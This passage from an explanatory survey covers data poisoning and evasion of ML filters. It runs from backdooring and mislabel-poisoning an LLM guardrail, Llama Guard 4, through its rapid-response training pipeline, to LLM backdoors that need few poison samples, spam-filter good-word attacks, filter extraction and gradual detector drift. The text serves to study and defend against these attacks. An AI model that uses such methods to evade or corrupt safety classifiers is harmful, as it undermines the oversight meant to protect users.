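For the target, the researchers chose Llama Guard 4, a guardrail with 12 billion parameters. They trained it further on 6,000 prompts. Half were ordinary queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and half were harmful prompts that Google's Gemini models had generated from 900 known jailbreaks. That is a little over three variants per jailbreak, so 18 poisoned jailbreaks lead to about 60 training examples:

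18 × 3,000 / 900 = 60, and 60 / 6,000 = 1%.

The attacker therefore supplied 2% of the jailbreaks and reached a poisoning rate of at most 1%, because the injection did not always work. Huang and colleagues write that a single input expands into "hundreds of poisoned training examples", which does not match their experiment. That description would be closer to the setup of Peng and colleagues, in which one jailbreak could lead to 1,000.

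With 1% poisoning, the guardrail wrongly blocked 100% of multiple-choice questions after an attack on that format. When attacks targeted a school or university subject, it blocked 98% of questions on professional law and 96% on econometrics, but only 47% on high school biology. The average across five targeted subjects was 78%, compared with about 5% for the other subjects. Without poisoning, the false positive rates on the format and subject tests were close to zero. Another attack made the guardrail block at least 95% of test queries that mentioned ChatGPT but fewer than 20% of those that mentioned Claude.

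A narrow attack like this is hard to see in overall figures. Suppose one query in 200 is about law and a poisoned guardrail blocks 98% of those legal queries. Its overall false positive rate rises by about half a percentage point, but lawyers find the service nearly useless.

The results for ordinary queries in general are less consistent. Huang and colleagues report a rate of up to 88% at 1% poisoning in their introduction, but 39% to 50% at 5% poisoning in their detailed results. An operator would probably notice either.

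In a second set of experiments, the researchers caused false negatives by giving the guardrail a backdoor, a learned exception that applies only when a prompt contains a certain cue. With the most effective backdoor, the guardrail let through 96 of 100 plainly harmful requests when the cue was present.

Jailbreaks were harder to get past the guardrail than plain requests. One cue worked for 73% of the plain requests, but for 22% to 66% of jailbreaks made with two common strategies and for none of those written in a cipher. This matters because the AI model behind the guardrail would refuse many plain requests anyway, so an attacker who wants an answer usually needs a jailbreak that gets past both the guardrail and the model. Still, some of the jailbreaks that got through used strategies the guardrail had just learned to block.

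This evidence is all experimental, and Huang and colleagues report no such attack in real use. They used only Gemini models as generators because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to write jailbreak variants, so a developer's own generator might respond differently to the injected text. Before publishing, they informed the developers they thought their findings might affect.

### Two partial defenses

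An operator can screen submissions before the generator reads them. Huang and colleagues had a small Gemini model inspect 300 clean jailbreaks and 126 poisoned ones of seven types. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Telling the two apart is difficult because a clean jailbreak is also a hostile text full of instructions, so it can look much like a poisoned one.

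At that miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 submissions to get 18 past the screen. For one type, the screen missed 24.1%, so about 75 would be enough. The attacker therefore has to send considerably more submissions than without the screen, and a sudden flood of similar jailbreaks might attract attention. Losing 3.8% of the clean submissions does the operator little harm, since other examples of the same strategy usually remain.

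Cleaning the flagged submissions worked badly. It removed the entire text in 35% of cases and left parts of the injection behind in 56%. Operators would do better to discard flagged submissions or pass them to a person.

For the other defense, Huang and colleagues replaced the generator with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to ignore injected instructions. The false positive rate on professional law fell from 98% to 0%. The result is strong but covers only one target, and the researchers did not adapt their handwritten injection to the new model. They cite other work in which adaptive attacks succeeded against SecAlign, and expect that automated methods could find injections for any generator. They report no test of this defense against the backdoor.

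Stopping the injection would also leave the guardrail vulnerable to poisoned training data. When the researchers put poisoned examples directly into the training set, again at a rate of 1%, the backdoor still worked. It also worked on Prompt Guard 2, a far smaller classifier with 86 million parameters. So an attacker who found another way to add examples to the training data would not need the generator.

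Unlike those two defenses, Sangfor's validation agent checks the text the generator produces and rejects harmless examples labeled as harmful. This kind of check should keep many mislabeled harmless texts out of the training set, though an attacker might be able to write examples that the checking model also misclassifies.

### How this compares with poisoning SpamBayes

The experiment is much like the dictionary attack, which trained SpamBayes to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. In both cases the attacker could add examples only to the harmful class and needed about 1% of the training set.

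| | SpamBayes (Nelson and colleagues) | Rapid response (Huang and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training set | About 10,000 emails | 6,000 prompts |
| Items the attacker wrote | 101 | 18 |
| Poisoned training examples | 101 | About 60 |
| False positive rate | 36% of all ham | Up to 100% of the targeted requests |
| False negative rate | Little change | Up to 96% when the cue is present |

The false positive rates are not directly comparable, because one covers all legitimate mail and the other covers a chosen type of request. The guardrail attack is closer in aim to the focused attack, which kept a single email out of an inbox. But the focused attacker had to guess the words of that email, while Huang and colleagues could make the guardrail block a whole subject without knowing what anyone would ask about it.

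Synthetic expansion is new. It multiplied the attacker's contribution only about threefold here, but the factor depends on how many variants the operator generates from each jailbreak. The dictionary attack needed messages with 90,000 words, an obvious warning sign, but a guardrail's poisoned training examples can look like ordinary prompts because a language model wrote them.

The false negatives differ more from the spam results. Poisoning the spam class made SpamBayes stricter, whereas Huang and colleagues produced false negatives by poisoning only the harmful class. An operator who protects the harmless examples and never mislabels a real attack as harmless could therefore still face an integrity attack.

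### Whether the number or the share matters

A production guardrail may learn from far more than 6,000 examples. Sangfor trained the first version of its guardrail on about 200,000 records, and 60 poisoned examples would be only 0.03% of those. They could still do damage if the attack requires a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share of the training data.

For backdoors in large language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to create this backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents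 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to updating a guardrail. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the backdoor needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

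This is probably because the trigger is rare or absent in clean data, so additional clean examples don't correct what the model learns about it. In the earlier SpamBayes example, 101 attack messages raised the raw score of a word found in 20 ham messages to 0.83. If the training set is ten times larger with the same proportions, they raise it to only 0.36. But if no ham message contains the word, they raise its score to nearly 1 however large the training set is.

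By the same reasoning, more clean data should help against some attacks on guardrails but not others. Law questions appear in ordinary traffic, so a larger sample of harmless ones would help counter an attempt to get them blocked. Similarly, Anthropic suggested generating more harmless biology examples to reduce its false positives on biology. More clean data would probably do little against a backdoor whose cue hardly ever appears in it. Huang and colleagues kept their training set at 6,000 examples, so we can't tell from their results which attacks would survive in a larger one.

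Applying the findings of Souly and colleagues to guardrails also takes some extrapolation. Many guardrails are language models, but the researchers tested only a few simple backdoors, in models that write answers. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors. They did not test whether a backdoor from a model's initial training would survive the safety training that developers normally add.

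An operator can act before settling the question, because a limit on how many training examples can come from one source, such as the cap in *Persona Guardrail*, restricts both the number of those examples and their share of the training data. With synthetic expansion, the limit has to cover the variants as well as the original submissions. It would also have to apply across accounts, because an attacker could submit 18 jailbreaks under 18 names.

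## Probing a filter to find what it lets through

An attacker who can't change what a filter learns can still send it test messages and see which ones it passes. Each visible verdict reveals a little about what the filter treats as innocent, which helps the attacker word the next message. This is evasion, since the filter itself stays the same. Its best-studied form is the good word attack, in which a spammer pads spam with words typical of legitimate email. The attack is passive if the spammer chooses the words without seeing any verdicts, and active if the spammer tests them on the filter first.

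### Ten thousand messages to one inbox

Graham-Cumming tried both versions in 2004 on POPFile, his own filter. The passive version was his random-word test, which succeeded 0.04% of the time. For the active version, he added a web bug, a remote image that loads when someone opens the message, so the sender can see that it arrived. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the random words in the messages that arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through.

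This is a slow way to learn. If random words worked as rarely as in the passive test, only about four of the 10,000 messages would have arrived, and a spammer learns very little from a message that the filter was going to block anyway. If every recipient has a personal filter, the spammer also has to start again for each one. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), thought the method impractical against one user but possibly useful against a large group that shares a filter.

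Spammers could also guess a person's vocabulary from the web, which took less effort than probing. In the mailing list discussion *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming reported that about 40% of the uncommon words near his email address on the web were "pure ham" to his filter. He found this method less effective than probing but still practical, which weakens Paul Graham's argument that spammers can't find out which words are innocent to a particular recipient.

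### A disputed test of SpamBayes

Wittel and Wu tested passive attacks on SpamBayes and on CRM114, another open-source filter. They trained both on public collections of 3,000 spam and 3,000 ham messages, then padded a short advertisement for spyware removal with up to 400 words. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes labeled 978 of 1,000 messages "unsure" when they contained 100 random dictionary words. When the 100 words came from a list of common English words, it labeled 943 of 1,000 as ham.

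SpamBayes developers doubted the result. Pitt (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, objected that the test message had lost almost all the header lines that real mail picks up on its way to the recipient. Pitt also suspected that 3,000 public ham messages contain more common words than one person's mail does. Meyer (2004), replying under the same title, added that the spam and ham came from different collections and that Wittel and Wu had removed spammy words from their list of common words.

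Meyer then reran the test with the same bare message, training the filter first on public mail and then on personal mail. The table shows how SpamBayes labeled 1,000 messages with 100 common words added.

| Test | Spam | Unsure | Ham |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wittel and Wu, public mail | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| Meyer, public mail | 0 | 219 | 781 |
| Meyer, personal mail | 505 | 495 | 0 |

With personal mail, Meyer found that the filter labeled no padded message as ham, at any length or under any of three training methods. The test message lacked the same headers in both runs, so the missing headers can't explain why the results differed. The training mail mattered more. Still, the filter labeled about half of the messages in the last row as unsure, which is a partial success for the spammer.

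### Good word attacks on Hotmail data

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much an attacker gains from seeing a filter's verdicts. They trained their own filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, then tested them on 10,000 later messages that other volunteers had received and labeled. They did not attack Hotmail itself.

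They compared two kinds of filter. Both give each word a weight, add up the weights in a message and block it if the total exceeds a threshold. In a naive Bayes filter, the weight depends only on how often the word appears in each class:

weight(w) = log [ P(w | spam) / P(w | ham) ].

Words typical of ham have negative weights. A maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression, chooses all the weights together so that the totals predict the training labels as well as possible. When each filter's threshold was set for a 10% false positive rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. Lowd and Meek attributed part of that high rate to users who had mislabeled messages.

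They tried three passive attacks:

- **Random dictionary words** made spam easier to catch, because so much spam already contained them.
- **Frequent English words** worked, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them.
- **Words that are much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam** worked best. The best list needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

The best word list was different for each filter. With the list built from Reuters news articles, a spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. A spammer with no feedback would not know which list to use.

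The active attacks began with a legitimate message that the filter passed. The researchers changed it step by step into a spam message until the filter blocked it. This gave them two messages that differed by a single word and lay on either side of the threshold. They then added dictionary words one at a time to the blocked message, and any word that made it pass was a good word. A longer search also ranked the good words by strength, using spammy words to offset them.

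The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in parentheses.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive, best word list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether the search is worth the effort depends on how many people share the filter. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 tests reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but thought even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that guards only 1,000 accounts. The quick search often needed fewer tests than its average, and in over 60% of runs it found 100 good words in fewer than 1,000 tests.

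### Why the more accurate filter was easier to beat

Without feedback, the maximum entropy filter needed more added words than naive Bayes, but with feedback it needed about a third as many. This is because the two filters spread their weights differently.

Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that adding a total of −1 would get the median blocked spam message past the filter. The average negative weight was about −0.02 in both filters, but the strongest sign of legitimate mail had a weight of −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and only −0.13 in naive Bayes. The maximum entropy filter relied heavily on a few very informative features, which an attacker will mostly miss by guessing but will find by testing every word.

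The researchers then trained a maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many tests, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. A heavier penalty might have helped further while lowering accuracy on ordinary mail. A test set that no attacker has touched therefore can't show which of two filters will better resist an attacker who can query them.

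### Retraining as an answer to evasion

Frequent retraining was the only defense that Lowd and Meek found effective. They modified the spam in half of their test messages, adding words from a list of 1,000 until each message got through or had 100 extra words. They added this half to the training data and tested the new filters on the other half.

Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam under the active attack that used the first good words found, and 87% less under the one that used the strongest good words. Maximum entropy blocked over 99% less under both attacks. After retraining, no attack reduced the amount of spam blocked by more than 0.15%, and most of the retrained filters blocked slightly more spam than the originals had without an attack.

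But Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filters against the same word lists used in the retraining. They did not search for new good words to use against the retrained filters, so the result shows only that retraining makes an old list useless. They wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Their setup also favored the defense, because they knew which messages were spam and chose how many copies of the modified messages to add by checking what worked best on test data.

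Later work supports the more limited conclusion. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, describe an experiment by Webb and others on about a million messages. The accuracy of four filters fell from up to 98% to between 50% and 75% on spam mixed with pieces of legitimate mail, and training on such mixtures improved it. Jorgensen and colleagues noted that a filter can learn the attackers' pattern as long as they keep to it. Their proposed defense depends less on knowing the added words. It splits each message into parts and blocks the message if any part looks like spam, so innocent text in one part can't offset an advertisement in another.

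Like the dictionary attack, retraining on padded spam can also cause false positives on mail that contains the added words. Wittel and Wu called for a study of this effect, and Lowd and Meek did not report false positive rates after retraining. An operator who retrains often to stop evasion should therefore test each new version of the filter on ordinary mail that contains those words.

### Why random verdicts help little

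A filter could also confuse attackers by sometimes giving the wrong verdict on purpose. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that this would defeat their own search methods, but expected attackers to adapt by repeating tests. Suppose a filter reverses 10% of its verdicts at random. An attacker who sends each test message five times and goes with the majority will be wrong about the filter's real verdict less than 1% of the time. The attacker has to send five times as many tests, but ordinary users still get all the extra errors.

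The operator could instead add noise only to messages near the threshold, where the attacker searches. But the attacker would then learn from inconsistent verdicts that a message is close to the threshold, which is useful in itself. Lowd and Meek did not test either version, so these arguments don't rest on measurements.

### What mail providers hide and limit

Mail providers can't keep every verdict secret, because anyone with an account can send test messages to it and see whether they reach the inbox. But providers can make each test less informative. Taylor and colleagues at Google saw that putting Gmail's spam scores in message headers would help people who download their mail to another program. They recognized that it would also help spammers, as would sorting the spam folder.

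Spammers have also used mail servers' error messages as feedback. *Master of Puppets* (2015), a study of the software behind the Cutwail spam network, recounts earlier findings that infected computers report the servers' error codes to their operators, who then remove nonexistent addresses from their lists. The operators learn which addresses exist, not how a filter classified a message, but the practice shows that spammers collect automatic feedback on a large scale.

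Stringhini, Egele and colleagues exploited this habit among spammers in *B@bel* (2012). When their system recognized an infected computer, it sent back a false "no such user" reply. In their experiments, this could stop later spam from the same spammer from reaching the recipient. The system has to recognize the sender first, because a false reply to a legitimate sender could cause the recipient to miss real mail.

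In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) drew on Google's experience to recommend that operators keep feedback minimal, delay it as long as possible, and avoid returning detailed error codes or confidence values. Bursztein also advised limiting how often each account or internet address can run a test, but warned that such limits had helped create a black market in accounts and addresses. Other underground services let criminals test malicious files against many antivirus products at once.

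Limiting how many test messages each account can send hinders a thorough search more than a quick one. At 200 test messages a day, one account would need about ten months for the thorough search, which finds the strongest words against naive Bayes, but only about two weeks for the quick search. With 31 accounts, the thorough search would take ten days. Limits therefore raise the price of an attack roughly in line with the price of an account, and they do nothing against a passive attack.

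Combining several kinds of detection also makes the search harder, because a message has to get past all of them. Gmail uses sender reputation, two types of classifier and other methods that Google doesn't disclose. Spammers have kept trying anyway, and Bursztein describes one who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical attachments. The spammer filled a hidden one with the names of reputable domains to mislead the filter.

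### The copied Proofpoint filter

The security company Proofpoint's email product exposed spam scores as well as verdicts. It wrote the scores into message headers, where outsiders could sometimes read them. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, released code that used these scores to build a copy of the filter.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, lists the steps. The researchers sent many emails through the product and collected the scores, which generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer mail. They trained a neural network to predict the score from the words in an email. They then searched this copy of the filter for words that raised the score, such as "calculation" and "asset", and words that lowered it, such as "software" and "unsub". They used what they learned to write malicious emails that scored well on the real system.

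Scores are more useful to an attacker than verdicts because every test gives a measurement. In a filter that adds up word weights, the change in the score after adding one word reveals that word's weight. An attacker who could see scores would need about 23,000 tests to measure all 23,000 dictionary words in the Hotmail experiment, whereas finding just the strongest good words from verdicts alone took nearly 62,000. A copy of the filter also lets the attacker continue the search offline, where the operator can't see or limit it.

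The US standards agency NIST published the weakness as a formal vulnerability in March 2020, under the number CVE-2019-20634. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputed how much it mattered in practice. The company rated its severity as low and gave several reasons:

- The copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam.
- Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes.
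- Most customers also used a newer system that adapts to each recipient.
- The scores reached outsiders in bounce messages, which other mail servers created when an address did not exist. Customers could prevent this by having the product check addresses first.

Proofpoint also told customers that they could remove the score header without making the product less effective. Hiding the scores therefore looks like a precaution with little downside, even if the attack was less serious than the researchers suggested. Frequent updates make an attacker's copy of the filter outdated only to the extent that they change the weights the attacker relies on.

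The case is an exercise by researchers, and neither Proofpoint nor MITRE reports that criminals used the copied filter. Proofpoint's classifiers did, however, often face emails that attackers had altered to trick them while keeping the text readable, according to Harvey Mudd College's *Defending NLP Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), which describes a student project for the company.

### A refusal is also a verdict

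A spammer needs a test account or a web bug to find out what happened to a message. Someone who prompts an AI model finds out at once, because they see whether the model answers. Developers therefore can't hide a guardrail's decision from attackers without hiding it from every user.

The operator can still decide how much else to reveal. A guardrail inside a chatbot can refuse a request without showing a score, whereas OpenAI's moderation model gives developers its scores. PromptRiskDB, a catalog of threats to AI systems, lists obscuring a model's outputs as a defense and includes the Proofpoint case among its examples. This defense protects only guardrails that the attacker can't download. If the guardrail is open, as Llama Guard is, the attacker can run an exact copy and read every score.

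Delay is also harder to use with a chatbot. A mail provider can hold a suspicious message for an hour without many people noticing, but a chatbot user expects an answer within seconds. The operator can instead delay the punishment, for example by closing an account days after the requests that exposed it. This would make it harder for the attacker to work out which request led to the ban, but the attacker would still have seen every refusal in the meantime.

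Account bans could work against searches like those on the Hotmail filters, since the quick search needed thousands of test messages to find a short list of good words, and most of those messages were blocked. But some honest users also get many refusals. At the 17.9% false positive rate that Anthropic measured on advanced biology questions before its test update, a biologist who asked 300 of them would get about 54 refusals. A ban after 50 refusals would therefore remove some of the experts the operator least wants to lose. Human review before a ban would reduce such mistakes but would also give the attacker more time.

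None of the email experiments measured how well bans, rate limits or hidden scores would protect a guardrail. The 2026 evidence is more informative about whether retraining can keep up. Guardrails can still be evaded. Anthropic's automated attacks kept pace with the best human ones across three generations of its classifiers. This comes closer to the test that Lowd and Meek left out, because it covers newer versions of the defense and not just one version with an old list of words. But Anthropic was attacking its own classifiers, so the result does not show how well an outsider would have done with limited accounts and the risk of a ban.

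Attacks and retraining also take similar amounts of time. Anthropic's attacks took one to two days, and Sangfor's retraining takes up to one day once staff have confirmed a failure. The comparison is only rough because these are different products. But the defender starts later, because an attacker can use a jailbreak as soon as the search succeeds, while rapid response and similar methods can begin only once the operator has noticed it.

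The search may give the operator an earlier warning, because Lowd and Meek's method produces many messages close to the threshold. If a guardrail's operator sends such uncertain cases to human labelers, as OpenAI does, the labelers may see some of an attacker's tests before the attacker has finished. Several near-identical prompts from one account would be a reason to look at the rest of its traffic.

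## Filters that train on their own verdicts

People can label only a small share of the messages a filter processes, so many operators also train on labels assigned by a program. The simplest method is self-labeling, in which the filter trains on its own verdicts, treating the messages it blocked as spam and those it delivered as ham. This is fast and costs almost nothing, but the filter's mistakes can become training data for its next version.

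### Why user reports leave most mail unlabeled

User reports cover only the filter's errors, and people who download their Gmail to another program may never see the reporting buttons. A training set also needs correctly classified messages, and Taylor and colleagues describe choosing them as a separate problem.

The easy solution is to treat every unreported message in the inbox as ham. Suppose 10,000 copies of a new advertisement reach users' inboxes and 30% of the recipients report it. The training set contains 3,000 copies labeled spam and 7,000 labeled ham. In a filter like SpamBayes, trained on equal amounts of spam and ham, a word found only in this advertisement gets a raw score of 3,000 / 10,000, or 0.3. The filter treats the word as a sign of legitimate mail, even though 3,000 people reported the advertisement and the spammer did nothing except send it. The score would be above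 0.5 only if more than half of the recipients reported the advertisement.

Taylor and colleagues think the problem is worse for blocked mail, because many users rarely check their spam folder. If the filter blocks a school newsletter by mistake and no parent corrects it, the newsletter goes into the training set as spam, and the next version of the filter is more likely to block the newsletter again.

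Google also used automatic verdicts more directly, counting Gmail's own classifications as well as user reports in each sender's reputation. A spammer whose first messages got through without many complaints could therefore gain a better reputation, which would help later messages get through. Taylor and colleagues call this a simple form of semi-supervised learning, in which a system learns from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. They found such methods very useful because they had a lot of mail and few labels.

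An operator could instead train only on the mistakes that users report. This keeps the filter from learning unreported spam as legitimate mail, but it leaves nearly all ordinary mail out of training and gives the few people who file reports much more influence.

### 341,700 one-word messages

In 2006, Graham-Cumming tested whether a spammer could exploit a filter that trains on everything it receives. He used a standard naive Bayes filter trained on a public mail collection. The filter classified each new message, then immediately trained on it using its own verdict as the label. He tested it on his own mail, which contained 6,658 ham and 3,417 spam messages. Without an attack, the filter caught 99.80% of the spam and blocked 0.06% of the ham.

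He then mixed in attack messages. Each had a body of one random eight-letter word, such as HLAHEJGE, and the header of a real spam message, so the filter always recognized it as spam. He ran the test eleven times, starting with no attack messages and adding ten more per real spam message each time. In the last run, with 341,700 attack messages, the filter caught less than 97% of the real spam. By his count, the attack got 101 spam messages delivered, or one for about every 3,400 attack messages.

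The attack works because Bayesian filters score a word partly by the share of spam that contains it. A word that appears in 500 of 5,000 spam messages and 10 of 5,000 ham messages has a raw score of 0.98 under the SpamBayes formula. If the filter learns 100 one-word messages for every real spam message, the spam total rises to 505,000. The word's share of spam falls from 10% to 0.1%, which is less than its 0.2% share of ham, and its score falls to 0.33. The attack has the same effect on every other word that its messages don't contain.

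The filter labeled every attack message correctly. The damage came from training on all of them, with no limit on how many near-worthless messages could enter the spam class. Unlike the dictionary attack, which made SpamBayes block more ham, this attack made the whole filter more lenient, so the false positive rate fell slightly once there were 40 attack messages per real spam message.

Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical and suggested two easy defenses. One is to regularly delete rarely seen words from the filter's database. If the filter divides by the number of messages, the operator must also subtract the deleted messages from the total, or the shares will stay low. The other is to train the filter only on its mistakes. It would then ignore the one-word messages, since it classifies them correctly.

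### Labels from another program

A filter that takes its training labels from a different program avoids confirming its own mistakes, but it can still be poisoned. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes the company's tests on DeepQuarantine, a neural network that picks out suspicious emails and delays them. The delay gives Kaspersky time to write new spam rules before scanning the emails again. DeepQuarantine uses only technical header data, such as the order of the header lines, the name of the mail program and the message's unique ID. Its training labels are the verdicts of Kaspersky's main anti-spam engine on mail to customers who have agreed to share data.

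The imagined attacker wants DeepQuarantine to delay a rival company's email. The attacker sends Kaspersky's customers messages with headers that resemble the rival's and an obvious sign of spam in the body, such as a known phishing link. The engine correctly labels the messages as spam because of the body. DeepQuarantine doesn't process the body, so it can only connect the label with headers like the rival's.

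When the attacker's messages made up more than 5% of the training set, the model was very likely to quarantine the rival's genuine mail. In a training set of 100 million emails, the attacker would need more than 5 million messages, and Securelist expects that monitoring would probably detect that many.

A second version of the attack needed far fewer poisoned messages. Some mail programs put the time into the message ID, so the testers gave the poisoned messages a timestamp from the day the new model would go into service. With this backdoor, a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which would be 100,000 messages out of 100 million, was enough to make the model treat the rival's mail as suspicious on that day. At higher rates, the model relied so heavily on the timestamp that it also quarantined more mail from other companies whose message IDs began with a timestamp.

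Neither attack noticeably changed the model's precision or its recall, the share of spam that it catches. This isn't surprising, because the testers had put the same proportion of poisoned messages into the test data, so a model that had learned the false lesson was marked correct on them. The rival's real mail would also be too small a part of the total to affect the averages much. An operator who draws test data from the same automatically labeled stream as the training data would have the same problem.

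Kaspersky found that a better check was to compare how the old and new models scored legitimate mail. It measured the distance between the two score distributions and compared it with the usual variation between models trained on clean data. This test caught most of the attacks but missed one with a timestamp a year in the future, because that backdoor had no effect on current mail. The results come from Kaspersky's own experiments and are not evidence that anyone has attacked DeepQuarantine in practice.

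### How far accepted messages can move a filter

An attacker may also move a self-labeling filter gradually, by sending messages just innocent enough for it to accept. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can move a very simple detector. It represents each message as a point, for example by counting short sequences of characters, and stores the mean of n accepted points. If a new point lies within a distance r of the mean, the detector accepts it and uses it to update the mean. The attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful message that lies outside this radius.

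The best strategy is to place each attack point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the harmful message. If the detector has a fixed memory, it drops an old point whenever it adds a new one. Each attack point then moves the mean by about r/n, and since the accepted region moves with the mean, the next attack point can lie a little further out. After N attack points, the mean has moved by

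shift = r × N / n.

If the detector keeps every point, each new one counts for less than the one before. The steps shrink to r/(n + 1), r/(n + 2) and so on, and the total is at most

shift = r × ln(1 + N / n).

For n = 1,000, these formulas give the first three columns of the table. The last column is for a fixed memory that receives a mix of honest and attack points.

| Shift needed | Attack points, fixed memory | Attack points, growing memory | Attacker's minimum share of mixed traffic |
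| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.18r | 180 | 197 | 15% |
| 1r | 1,000 | 1,718 | 50% |
| 5r | 5,000 | 147,413 | 83% |

A growing memory protects very well against a shift of 5r but hardly at all against a shift of 0.18r. The small shift is more realistic in the one setting where Kloft and Laskov measured the distance. Using real web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers, they found that the attacks lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the accepted region.

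The second and third columns assume that all new points come from the attacker. In mixed traffic, honest points pull the mean back. Let v be the attacker's share of the accepted points and d the distance that the mean has already moved. An attack point pushes the mean outward by r/n, while an honest point pulls it back by d/n on average. The two effects balance when v × r = (1 − v) × d, so the shift levels off near

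d = r × v / (1 − v).

An attacker with 10% of the traffic can expect to move the mean by at most about 0.11r, however long the attack lasts. With n = 1,000, the mean moves 99% of that distance within 5,000 points, of which the attacker wrote about 500.

This limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting all honest points. As the accepted region moves, honest points on the far side may fall outside it. The attacker's share of the accepted points then rises, and the mean can move further. To limit this, the operator can test the detector on honest data kept out of training and stop the updates if the false positive rate gets too high. With that rate capped at 0.5%, the limit for an attacker with 10% of the traffic rises only from 0.11r to about 0.12r.

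The longer journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012), tests these predictions on the web requests. For the attack type furthest out, the formula predicts that the attacker needs 15.2% of the traffic. In simulation, the attack worked at 16% and failed at 14%. For the closest one, the predicted share was 5.5%, and the attack worked at 6% but not at 4.5%. When the attacker controlled all new traffic, replacing 2% to 35% of a 250-point training set, or at most about 88 requests, was enough. The researchers assumed the attacker knows the detector and its training data. They hid the poisoning text in a part of the request that web servers ignore.

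Kloft and Laskov also tried choosing more carefully which old point to drop, by removing the one closest to each new point. This keeps the remaining points varied, but the mean still moved in proportion to the number of attack points. When the data had many dimensions, as text usually does, this rule could be even less secure than the simpler ones.

### The price of a long memory

A long memory protects a detector against poisoning because new data has little effect, but this also slows learning from unpoisoned data. Suppose a detector has learned from 100,000 messages and keeps them all. After 1,000 messages of a new kind, its mean has moved only about 1% of the way toward them. The mean of a detector that keeps only the latest 1,000 messages has moved all the way. The detector with the longer memory would be of little use against a phishing campaign that changes every hour.

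The operator can choose something in between. With a fixed memory of 10,000 points instead of 1,000, a shift of 0.18r takes 1,800 attack points instead of 180, but the detector also needs ten times as many honest messages to adapt to a real change.

Limiting the attacker's share seems a better option, because the formula for the maximum shift in mixed traffic does not contain n. If an operator can hold the attacker to 1% of the training data, the mean will move by about 0.01r at most, even if the memory is short. But it is hard to know which messages come from the same attacker. Securelist recommends preventing a few users or internet addresses from supplying most of the training data, but notes that attackers can get around this with a botnet, a network of infected computers with many different addresses.

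A filter can stop updating when false positives rise, but Kloft and Laskov warn that too strict a limit would leave updates switched off almost permanently. An attacker might also trigger the limit on purpose to keep the filter from learning about the next campaign.

### Boiling the frog

The best-known experiments on slow poisoning used network traffic. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports attacks on a detector that looks for unusual traffic volumes in a large network, such as a flood of requests meant to overload a server. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in how measurements vary together. It learns four such patterns from past traffic and raises an alarm when new traffic departs too far from them.

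An attacker who plans to flood a particular route can prepare by sending irregular extra traffic along it during the week before. The detector then learns to treat large swings on that route as normal. In tests using measurements from Abilene, an American research network, the detector missed 4% of floods when it had trained on clean data. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links doubled this rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%.

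In the "boiling frog" version, the attacker gradually increases the extra traffic over several weeks. After three weeks of 5% weekly increases, the detector missed half of the floods. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) compares weekly growth rates from 1% to 15%. At 5% and 15%, the attack became much more successful within a few weeks. Slower attacks took many weeks to become as successful, but were harder to notice.

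Giving the detector more patterns to learn did not help. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, therefore developed a defense based on robust statistics, which limits how much a few extreme values can affect a result. Ordinary PCA looks for the directions with the most variance, which depends on squared deviations, so a few large bursts of traffic can change the result a lot. The robust version uses a measure of spread that gives such bursts much less weight. According to *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), it resists the poisoning and also raises fewer false alarms than ordinary PCA after training on poisoned data.

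Robust methods work best when the poisoned data is extreme and makes up a small part of the whole. Many ordinary-looking messages from a spammer would be harder to discount. These methods can also slow learning, since the first messages of a real new campaign are unusual too.

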